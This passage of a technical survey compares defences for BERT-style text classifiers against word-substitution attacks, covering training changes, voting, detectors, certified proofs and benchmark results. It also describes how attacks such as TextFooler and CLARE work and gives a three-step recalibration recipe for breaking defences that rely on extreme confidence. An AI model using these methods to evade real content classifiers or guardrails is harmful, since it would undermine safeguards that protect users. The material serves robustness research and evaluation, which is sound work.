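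### Changing the target or the loss

The remaining methods use the original texts and change only what the classifier learns from them.

**Label smoothing** lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% and raises the targets for the other classes above zero. With *K* classes and a smoothing factor α, the correct class gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. Yang, Roth and colleagues used α = 0.45 in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) and saw no further gain in robustness above that value. On AG News, which has four topics, this gives targets of 66.25% for the correct topic and 11.25% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(66.25 / 11.25) = 1.77, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a wider gap always lowers the loss.

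They also tested adversarial label smoothing, which gives the whole 45% to the class to which the classifier currently assigns the lowest probability. Why either version helps against word substitution is an open question. One plausible reason is that a smoothed target penalises too wide a gap between class scores, which discourages the classifier from letting any single word contribute very much to that gap.

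**Flooding** keeps the training loss from staying close to zero. It replaces the average loss *L* of a batch with |L − b| + b, where *b* is the flood level. With a flood level of 0.2, a loss of 0.5 stays 0.5 and training proceeds as usual. A loss of 0.05 becomes 0.35, and the next update raises the original loss instead of lowering it. The average loss therefore hovers around 0.2. If every text has the same loss, this corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the correct class. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea to protect BERT from attacks. Since *b* applies to the batch average, individual texts can still have extreme probabilities.

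**High-temperature training**, which Wang and Lin call TTSO, divides the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes, the effect is as follows:

| Gap between the logits | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73.1% |
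| 30 | almost 100% | 95.3% |

To reach a probability of 95.3% at a temperature of 10, the classifier needs a gap of 30 between its logits, instead of the 3 it needs at a temperature of 1. It also keeps learning from texts it already labels correctly. The loss changes with the correct logit at a rate of (p − 1)/T, where p is the probability of the correct label and T is the temperature. At a gap of 10, this rate is −0.000045 for a temperature of 1 and −0.027 for a temperature of 10, about 600 times as large.

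Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained at a temperature of 200 and normalised the gradients to avoid losing clean accuracy. They reason that wider gaps between logits put a text further from the boundary between classes, so an attacker has to change the logits more. But scaling up the classification head would also widen the gaps without protecting any text, so high-temperature training can help only if it changes more than the scale of the logits. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work. The wide gaps also produce extreme probabilities at the normal temperature, which can misdirect an attack's search and make a classifier look more robust than it is.

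Label smoothing encourages a small gap between a classifier's logits, while high-temperature training encourages a large one. Researchers report that both methods help classifiers withstand word substitutions, so the size of the gap alone can't explain either result.

Wang and Lin's TTSO++, published in 2025, varies the temperature with the classifier's uncertainty:

T = T_base + α × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula contradicts the description before it, in which an uncertain prediction should get a lower temperature and a confident one a higher temperature. The formula raises the temperature when uncertainty is high, so it would need a minus sign to match the description.

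The difference between the formula and the description is small at the default settings, a base temperature of 10 and an α of 0.5. With two classes, the entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature ranges from 10 to 10.35 under the formula and from 9.65 to 10 under the description. A large advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO at a fixed temperature of 10 would therefore be surprising. Wang and Lin have released their code, and anyone reimplementing the method should check which sign the code uses.

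### Choosing a method

The table compares what the methods require. A pass is one forward and one backward run through the network, and *K* is the number of search steps. Ordinary fine-tuning takes one pass per text. The counts follow from the algorithms and exclude the computation needed to tune hyperparameters.

| Method | Needed besides labelled texts | Passes per training text |
|---|---|---|
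| Label smoothing, flooding, high temperature | Nothing | 1 |
| Random words | A vocabulary | 1 |
| SP-Defense | A vocabulary and word counts for each class | About 1.5 |
| A2T | Near-synonyms and a similarity model | Up to 1.2, plus the attack |
| FreeLB, TAVAT | A limit on the shift | K |
| PGD | A limit on the shift | K + 1 |
| ASCC, DNE | A synonym list | K or slightly more |

Methods without a word list have an advantage if the attacker is unknown. Wang and Lin argue that a defender should not rely on knowing where an attacker gets synonyms, so they favour changing the loss. This is a good reason not to depend on ASCC or DNE alone, but it doesn't rule out training on altered texts. Training with A2T also made BERT harder to attack with A2T-MLM, and vice versa, so some of the protection carries over to other sources of replacements. For a guardrail whose users can type anything, SP-Defense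 covers substitutions of arbitrary words with a high flip capability, which defences based on near-synonyms don't.

A builder can also combine methods. Raina and colleagues added high-temperature training to PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and training on adversarial examples. In each case it improved accuracy under attacks not used in training. The best temperature was similar for all the attacks they tried, so a builder can tune it against one attack. Too high a temperature lowers accuracy.

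Synonyms are unavailable for many languages and for most brand names and slang. In these cases, ASCC and DNE can't be used, and A2T is hard to use. FreeLB and TAVAT need only the model's embeddings, and SP-Defense needs only words and labels. A2T-MLM can take replacements from a masked language model in the right language, but it still needs a similarity model, and its replacements are more likely to change the meaning.

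When computing power is short, label smoothing is the easiest method to try, since it changes only the targets. However, tuning the smoothing factor can take as much computation as FreeLB. Wang and Lin tried five factors, which takes as many passes as one FreeLB run with five steps. FreeLB's extra computation matters more for larger encoders. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal logic, used FreeLB on a base-size model but switched to a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, for the large one. This loss takes less computation and had given the same result on the smaller model.

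## Protecting a classifier in use and proving its answers stable

Some defences work while the classifier is in use. They classify several altered copies of a text and choose its label by vote, or they flag texts that show signs of an attack. Other methods try to prove that no substitution of a certain kind can change the label, which has turned out to be difficult for BERT.

### Voting on altered copies

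An attack searches for a particular combination of words that the classifier gets wrong. Changing some words at random often breaks that combination. Hauser and colleagues built a two-step defence on this idea.

The first step takes place during training. For every batch, the program uses gradients to find the most influential 40% of the words in each text, excluding stop words. It replaces each of them with a word chosen at random from those whose counter-fitted similarity to the original is above 0.5, and trains on the original and altered texts together. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to one minus its similarity, because attacks tend to use less similar words. If two candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the program picks the second 80% of the time.

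The second step runs whenever the classifier labels a text. The program makes eight copies of the text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, again skipping stop words. It then adds up each class's logits over the copies and picks the class with the largest total. Suppose an attack has pushed the correct class's logit below that of a wrong class. If the correct class leads by 3, 1, −2, 4, 2, −1, 3 and 2 in the eight copies, its total lead is 12, so the program picks it even though two copies still get the wrong label.

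| Defence | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Training step only | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Voting only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both steps | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

Voting without the training step lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost 7 points, probably because an ordinary classifier hasn't been trained on texts with so many replaced words. Eight copies also require eight passes through the network, but four work nearly as well. On AG News, four copies corrected 92.1% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the trained classifier, compared with 93.0% for 32 copies.

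Hauser and colleagues got the 3.9% by running TextFooler against the classifier without voting, then checking which adversarial examples survived the vote. About 7.5% did, and 7.5% of 52.4% is 3.9%. They acknowledge that they never attacked both steps together, so the figure doesn't measure how well an attack on the whole system would do. An attacker whose queries go through the vote could keep searching until a text gets past it, although Hauser and colleagues expect this to be hard because random answers make it difficult to tell which words matter.

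The defence also used the same similarity threshold as the attack, which a defender would not normally know. Because the copies are random, the same text can get different labels at different times.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes a voting method that needs no extra training. It makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each copy for AG News, or 80% for IMDB reviews, skipping very frequent words. If the label that wins the vote across the copies differs from the classifier's ordinary answer, the method flags the text as adversarial and returns the winning label. For BERT on AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 61.3% to 92.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 94.6%. On IMDB, accuracy under attack rose from 9.5% to 89.1%.

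Clean accuracy fell surprisingly little, given that Hauser and colleagues replaced fewer words and lost much more accuracy when they skipped the training step. The choice of synonyms may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used WordNet synonyms and at most six neighbours from the word vectors, while Hauser and colleagues drew from every word above their threshold. Averaging over 25 copies instead of eight probably helped too.

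The BERT results again come from attacks that did not take the vote into account. TextFooler did attack the whole system, vote included, in a smaller test on an older network, and accuracy stayed at 85.0%. The AG News attack was also unusually weak, since other groups' runs of TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to less than 20%.

Randomness may protect a classifier mainly by disrupting the attack's search. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a classifier trained on texts with randomly hidden words. The classifier withstood attacks best when it used a single randomly masked copy of the input, and became more vulnerable as it averaged over more copies. If the classifier itself had become more robust, averaging over more copies should not have made it easier to attack.

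### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious texts, which the owner can then reject or send to a person. Because most attacks insert rare words, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues proposed a word-frequency check that replaces rare words with their most frequent synonyms. It flags the text if the probability of the predicted label then drops sharply.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for words that don't fit their context. They use ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with an unusual pretraining task. A masked language model replaces some of the words in a text, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses this discriminator without further training:

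1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier processes the text before and after this change.
4. The program flags the text if the probability of the originally predicted label changes by more than about 0.3.

In one example, an attack made the classifier label a sports item "science and technology" with a probability of 63%. With the suspicious words hidden, the classifier gave "sports" 98%, which left at most 2% for the wrong label. The wrong label's probability had fallen by at least 61 percentage points, so the program would flag the text.

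Ordinary texts usually pass because the words that look most like replacements tend to be names and rare terms, and hiding these rarely changes the label. Detectors that use gradients to choose which words to hide often remove the words the correct label depends on, which causes false alarms when they hide several.

The table shows the share of adversarial examples against BERT that each detector caught when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts.

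| Attack | AG News, word frequency | AG News, RTD-Guard | IMDB, word frequency | IMDB, RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% |

RTD-Guard does well even against BAE, perhaps because BAE's replacements come from a masked language model, like those in the discriminator's own training.

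A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The computation time is manageable. Zhu and colleagues needed 35.3 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone. An attacker can also mislead a detector. When Wang and colleagues let the PWWS attack query the word-frequency check along with an older network, accuracy fell to 45.4%, compared with 75.8% when the attack did not query the check.

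### Certified robustness

Certified robustness rules out harmful substitutions within a defined set of changes, including any that attacks have missed. Let S(i) be the set of words allowed at position *i*, including the original word. A classifier *f* is certifiably robust on a text *x* with correct label *y* if a proof shows that

f(x′) = y for every text x′ whose word at each position *i* comes from S(i).

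Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. No attack that uses only the same substitution sets can reduce accuracy below this figure. Accuracy under the worst attack may be higher, because a proof can fail even when no harmful substitution exists.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows up to eight near-synonyms per word and uses a language model to exclude those that fit the text badly. The median IMDB review still had 10^31 possible versions, so a proof has to cover them all without testing each one.

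### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every number in the network, starting with the embeddings. For example, the one-word review "great" might have "good" and "superb" as its allowed synonyms, and each embedding might have two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first layer computes h1 = 2a − b and h2 = a + b. The positive logit minus the negative logit is then h1 − 0.5 × h2.

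| Word | a | b | h1 | h2 | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| superb | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Calculated range | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 0.25 to 1.70 |

The lowest possible h1 is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the highest h2 is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. The lead is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.85 = 0.25. This is above zero, so none of the three words can change the label. In a longer text, every position has its own ranges, and one calculation covers all combinations of synonyms.

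The calculated range is wider than the real one because no word produces both the lowest h1 and the highest h2. If the network also subtracted 0.3 from the lead, all three words would still get the positive label, and the smallest lead would be 0.15. But the calculated lower bound would be −0.05, so the proof would fail.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight ranges. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst loss, and gradually widened the allowed ranges during training. Accuracy on adversarial IMDB reviews was 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts. The networks were small, and none was BERT. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), a convolutional network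 scored 81.7% on IMDB with this training and 89.7% without it.

In a deep transformer, the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Attention makes the problem worse. If a text has two tokens and both attention scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight of the first token can be anywhere from

e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^1) = 12% to e^1 / (e^1 + e^−1) = 88%.

The layer then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values. This widens the ranges, and the next layer starts from them. If each layer tripled the width, BERT-base's 12 layers would multiply it by 3^12, or about 530,000. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT because the bounds widen exponentially with depth.

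*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that interval methods don't apply to models that split words into pieces, as BERT's tokenizer does. A synonym may split into a different number of pieces than the original word, and then the positions in the two texts no longer match.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, takes a vote, and proves that changing a limited number of words can't overturn the result. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for any classifier, including BERT. However, it applies only to the vote, not to the classifier's answer on the original text alone.

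RanMASK makes the copies by hiding words. Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy shows two of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 2/20, or 10%, of the copies. The other 90% are identical to copies of the original text and get the same labels. The attack can therefore lower the correct class's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If that class had more than 60% of the vote before the attack, it still has more than half afterwards.

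With *n* words, of which *k* are visible, the share of copies that show at least one of *d* changed words is

1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *n*. For the 20-word text this gives:

| Changed words | Copies that show at least one | Share of the vote needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | more than 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | more than 69.5% |
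| 3 | 28.4% | more than 78.4% |
| 5 | 44.7% | more than 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | no proof possible |

This proof holds for any new word, so it needs no list of synonyms and also covers attacks that insert a word like "Linux" into business news. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same argument to systems that rank texts.

The proof works only if most words are hidden, so the classifier must label each text from a few scattered words. These are often enough to identify a news topic. *MaskPure* (2024) lists an accuracy of 91.1% for RanMASK on AG News with 90% of the words hidden, and 96.2% with 40% hidden. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than other defences and that its masking rate needed tuning.

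*MaskPure* also reports how many words can be changed while more than half of the texts keep a certified correct label. It gives five with 90% of the words hidden and one with 40% hidden. The second figure can't follow from the argument above, because with 40% hidden a changed word would be visible in 60% of the copies, enough to outvote the rest. The published counts may follow a different convention, so a builder should recalculate them before relying on them.

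A 20-word text has only 190 possible copies with two words left visible, so a program can classify them all. A 43-word news item has 123,410 possible copies with four words visible, so the program has to estimate the result from a sample. If 800 of 1,000 random copies are classified correctly, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share among all copies above 74.1% with 99.9% confidence. That is enough to guarantee the answer against two changed words, which requires 67.9%, but not three, which requires 75.9%. Sampling leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, and it takes 1,000 passes through the network for each text.

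SAFER, another smoothing method, replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. Its proof depends on how much the synonym sets overlap. Suppose "film" and "movie" each have ten possible replacements and share eight. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", 80% of the randomized copies can stay the same, so the vote shifts by at most 20 percentage points. But if an attacker can change 20 words this way, the share of unaffected copies may fall to 0.8^20, or about 1%, and the proof fails.

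Larger overlaps make the proof stronger but force the method to treat unrelated words as interchangeable. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that gaining some robustness with SAFER required lowering clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. The same paper introduces CISS, which smooths the model's internal representation of a text instead of its words. It reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

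### Growth bounds

Two recent methods limit how fast a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud's Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) contains an upper limit M(j) on the size of the output's derivative with respect to each input number *j*. If a replacement changes the inputs by δ(j), then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M(j) × |δ(j)|.

Suppose the output can change by at most 1.5 per unit change in one input and 0.5 per unit change in another. If a synonym changes these inputs by 0.4 and 0.6, the output can change by at most 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the output is the correct logit's lead, a lead of 2.0 means the label can't change. Training adds the sum of the per-input limits to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its inputs.

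*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope changes, and adds a term for them to the right-hand side of the inequality. But GBM's limits already hold for every input the method considers, so the inequality is true without the extra term, which can only loosen it. Any benefit of limiting the second derivatives must therefore come from the effect on training.

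GBM covers convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer design for processing sequences, while S-GBT covers only the first two. Neither method bounds BERT. Bouri and Saoud used BERT with frozen weights to supply embeddings to an LSTM or a convolutional network, but their bound starts at BERT's output. Replacing one word can change that output at every position, and the method does not limit these changes. For the LSTM, they calculate the bound only for the last step in each direction, which does not limit the effect of words further from that step.

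The papers report "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% for GBM on IMDB and 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics. Their results tables list these same figures as accuracy under one attack, PSO, which searches for combinations of substitutions, so the figures do not measure how often a proof succeeded.

The S-GBT figure also counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the classifier got about 57% of all texts right under attack. GBM scored 67.3% under the same attack on the same dataset. If GBM's figure includes all the sampled texts, as its definition suggests, S-GBT did about 10 points worse than GBM. The later paper states that S-GBT did 23.4 points better.

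### What a proof leaves out

A proof that covers a word's synonym set doesn't apply to replacements outside that set. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified methods assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which is unrealistic. In their comparison on IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.5% with SAFER and 10.3% with no defence. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours per word, so many of its replacements may have been outside the sets SAFER was built to handle.

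The sets can also contain words that are not synonyms, as the human ratings of TextFooler's replacements suggest. Jia and colleagues' smaller sets and language model check should exclude some of the worst candidates, but probably not all. If the set for "riveting" includes "baffling", a positive review can be proved stable only if the classifier keeps the positive label when "baffling" replaces "riveting", even though the changed review may be negative.

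Masking proofs need no synonym sets, but without them the proofs are more likely to cover substitutions that change a sentence's meaning. If RanMASK certifies the positive label of "It is always funny" against any one-word change, it also guarantees a positive label for "It is never funny".

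## How vanilla and defended classifiers compare

A fair comparison requires training vanilla and defended versions of the same encoder on the same texts, then running the same attacks on both. Xu and colleagues did this for SP-Defense, and Wang and Lin did it for eight defences that shift the embeddings or change the loss. The older 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues covered two datasets and only defences developed before that year, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

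### SP-Defense and simpler training against single-word attacks

Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense, which trains on damaging single-word replacements, with A2T and with training on random replacements. The results below are for BERT. SP-Attack changes one word per text, and a lower attack success rate means a stronger defense.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | SP-Attack success | Training time (hours) |
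|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Vanilla | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% | – |
| AG News | Random words | 92.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 66.2% | 1.1 |
| AG News | A2T | 93.4% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 62.7% | 15.0 |
| AG News | SP-Defense | 94.3% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 33.7% | 1.4 |
| MR | Vanilla | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% | – |
| MR | Random words | 87.5% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 0.7 |
| MR | A2T | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 3.5 |
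| MR | SP-Defense | 87.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| SST-2 | Vanilla | 80.6% | 74.7% | 76.6% | 82.1% | – |
| SST-2 | Random words | 79.8% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 77.9% | 0.5 |
| SST-2 | A2T | 80.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 7.1 |
| SST-2 | SP-Defense | 79.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 68.8% | 1.1 |
| HATE | Vanilla | 94.5% | 72.6% | 71.4% | 92.1% | – |
| HATE | Random words | 94.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 89.2% | 0.7 |
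| HATE | A2T | 93.4% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 87.3% | 13.6 |
| HATE | SP-Defense | 93.7% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 64.4% | 1.4 |

SP-Defense lowered SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for A2T and 8.2 for random words. Extra training can't explain its lead over random words, because both classifiers trained for the same additional 20,000 batches. SP-Defense also took between a third and a tenth of A2T's training time, and it reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

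Accuracy under attack rose from about 16% to 63% for the AG News classifier, but only from 14% to 25% for the SST-2 classifier. On SST-2, A2T and SP-Defense are effectively tied, because each success rate is based on about 800 attacked texts and has a margin of error of roughly three points.

RoBERTa improved even more than BERT on three datasets. SP-Attack's success rate fell from 78.7% to 14.9% on AG News, from 85.9% to 26.9% on MR and from 86.1% to 32.3% on HATE, but rose slightly on SST-2, from 68.1% to 70.8%. DistilBERT improved by about 21 points on average but not on MR, where the rate went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

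The DistilBERT result on MR may have more to do with the vanilla classifier than with the defence. SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of texts against vanilla BERT and 92.2% against DistilBERT trained on random words, so 73.2% against vanilla DistilBERT looks unusually low. This does not explain RoBERTa's failure on SST-2, where the success rates for all four RoBERTa classifiers were between 67% and 71%.

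### Robustness on new sentences

On MR, SP-Defense mostly protected the sentences the classifier was trained on. After the defense, ρ was 99.8% for training sentences but only 83.1% for test sentences. The share of the vocabulary that could flip an average sentence fell from 13.6% to 0.2% for training sentences, but only from 22.8% to 16.9% for test sentences, which still leaves about 3,400 of 20,000 words.

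MR's small size is probably part of the cause, as it was for the vanilla classifier. The improvement carried over much better on HATE, where the share for test sentences fell from 28.6% to 7.5%.

On MR, A2T slightly lowered ρ on test sentences, yet reduced SP-Attack's success by 24 points. A possible reason is that A2T trains on near-synonyms, which may protect against the replacements that get past SP-Attack's similarity limit but not against the thousands of unrelated words that count towards ρ.

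### Attacks that change several words

SP-Defense helped much less against attacks that can keep changing words. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler: vanilla | TextFooler: A2T | TextFooler: SP-Defense | CLARE: vanilla | CLARE: A2T | CLARE: SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.2% | 58.7% | 60.9% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| MR | 72.4% | 64.6% | 60.1% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 80.4% |
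| SST-2 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 84.7% |
| HATE | 57.2% | 53.3% | 55.8% | 83.6% | 83.1% | 75.6% |

On average, SP-Defense lowered TextFooler's success rate by about 5 points, CLARE's by about 6, and BAE's by about 4. Nearly all of BAE's drop was on HATE.

On AG News, SP-Defense cut CLARE's single-change successes from 32.6% of texts to 19.0%, but successes with several changes rose from 51.8% to 62.4%. When the first change no longer flipped the label, CLARE usually succeeded by making a second or third.

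CLARE's one-word successes fall even though CLARE doesn't use the gradients that SP-Defense and SP-Attack both depend on, so the protection isn't limited to the kind of search the classifier trained against. SP-Defense is worth its extra hour of training for an owner who worries about a leaked list of powerful words, but it does little against someone who can query the classifier freely and change as many words as needed.

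### Embedding shifts, label smoothing and high temperatures

Wang and Lin attacked every text in their test sets, including all 1,821 in SST-2. The accuracy figures below are for BERT. The training times are for RoBERTa on SST-2, given as multiples of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes.

| Training | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Accuracy under TextFooler, SST-2 | Accuracy under TextFooler, MR | Training time |
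|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 91.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 12.9% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 35.3% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 1.1 |

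The three methods that shift embeddings (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) gained little on SST-2 for the extra training time they needed. PGD took more than six times as long to train and gained two points. For RoBERTa, FreeLB lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 7.8% to 6.4%.

These methods can be worth trying on a topic classifier even if they do little on film reviews. Raina and colleagues used the same settings for PGD and FreeLB with DeBERTa. On MR, a film review dataset, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to between 19% and 20%. On AG News, a news topic dataset, it rose from 31.6% to 45.9% with PGD and 44.1% with FreeLB, while ASCC, which searches among synonyms, reached 49.8%.

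Label smoothing raised BERT's accuracy by less than ten points in either column, but it adds almost nothing to the training time. It helped the other encoders more, raising DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 8.6% to 22.2%.

The two high-temperature methods, TTSO and TTSO++, are far ahead of the other defences in the table. TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 24 comparisons across three encoders, four datasets and two attacks, although by only 0.2 to 4.1 points. The gain of more than 35 points for 10% more training time may overstate the improvement in robustness, because high-temperature training also produces very high probabilities, which can stop an attack from finding errors that are still there.

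### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

Most attacks choose which words to change by tracking the probability of the correct label. If that probability stays near 100% whatever the attack changes, it can't be used to identify which words matter.

Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is thin and the jokes fall flat" negative, with the negative logit 4 higher than the positive one. The table shows this gap after deleting one word, first for the original classifier and then for a copy whose logits are all ten times larger.

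| Deleted word | Lead | Probability of "negative" | Lead × 10 | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98.2% | 40 | 100% |
| flat | 1.0 | 73.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| thin | 2.5 | 92.4% | 25 | 100% |
| plot | 3.5 | 97.1% | 35 | 100% |

An attack on the ordinary classifier immediately ranks "flat" as the most important word and "thin" as the second. Against the copy, "thin" and "plot" look equally unimportant, because all three values of 100% are exactly the same number in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The same problem arises when the attack compares synonyms. Yet the copy gives every possible text the same label as the ordinary classifier, so it has the same adversarial examples.

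Raina and colleagues call the resulting gain an illusion of robustness. They demonstrated it by scaling up the logits of a trained DeBERTa classifier. The attacks then ranked the words very differently, with an average correlation of 0.29 between TextFooler's rankings before and after scaling. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%, although scaling did not change the classifier's predictions.

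An attacker can undo this by recalibrating the classifier, which takes three steps:

1. Collect labelled texts and find the temperature *T* that minimises the average of −log p(correct label) when the logits are divided by *T*.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the classifier that divides its logits by this *T*.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original classifier.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so every text that fools the copy also fools the original. The owner of a classifier can run the same procedure as a test. Raina and colleagues did so for several DeBERTa classifiers on MR:

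| Classifier | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Vanilla with scaled-up logits | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Trained with normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| High temperature with normalised gradients | 56.6% | 26.8% |

Developers can create an illusion of robustness without intending to. Normalising gradients, which means rescaling every training update to the same length, raised the vanilla classifier's average confidence on ordinary texts from 97.1% to 99.96%, and that was enough to make it seem more than twice as robust. DDi-AT, a defence adapted from image recognition, includes this step. It appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy was only 18.4% after recalibration.

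Very low confidence can also weaken an attack. When the researchers pushed every probability close to 50%, ordinary recalibration didn't fully work, and they had to search for the temperature at which an attack was most effective. This search takes many more attack runs, so they recommend ordinary recalibration as the minimum for every evaluation.

### High-temperature training after recalibration

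High-temperature training has a real effect, but a much smaller one than it first appears. In the table above, it seemed to raise DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by about 38 points over the recalibrated classifier with normalised gradients. After recalibration, the gain was only 8 points, and results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across training runs.

Wang and Lin describe no recalibration before their attacks. Raina and colleagues' test of BERT on MR at a training temperature of 10, the same as TTSO's, is the closest check on their results. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 25.9%, compared with 21.0% for the vanilla classifier, a gain of about 5 points. Wang and Lin reported a gain of about 31 points, from 3.9% to 35.3%. The two vanilla scores are so far apart that the set-ups must differ in some way, but the smaller gain is the safer expectation.

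Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's success to better-calibrated confidence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the DeBERTa result, in which training at a high temperature left the classifier in need of recalibration. Until someone recalibrates the TTSO and TTSO++ classifiers and attacks them again, their lead in the benchmark is not good evidence that they resist substitutions better than classifiers trained with label smoothing.

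Label smoothing is probably less affected. With two classes and the smoothing factors that Wang and Lin tried, the target for the correct class lies between 75% and 95%, far from either extreme. Recalibrating would still be an easy way to check.

The gain that remains after recalibration also depends on the amount of training data. A temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5% with the full AG News training set, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% with 10,000 training texts. Raina and colleagues have no explanation for this yet.

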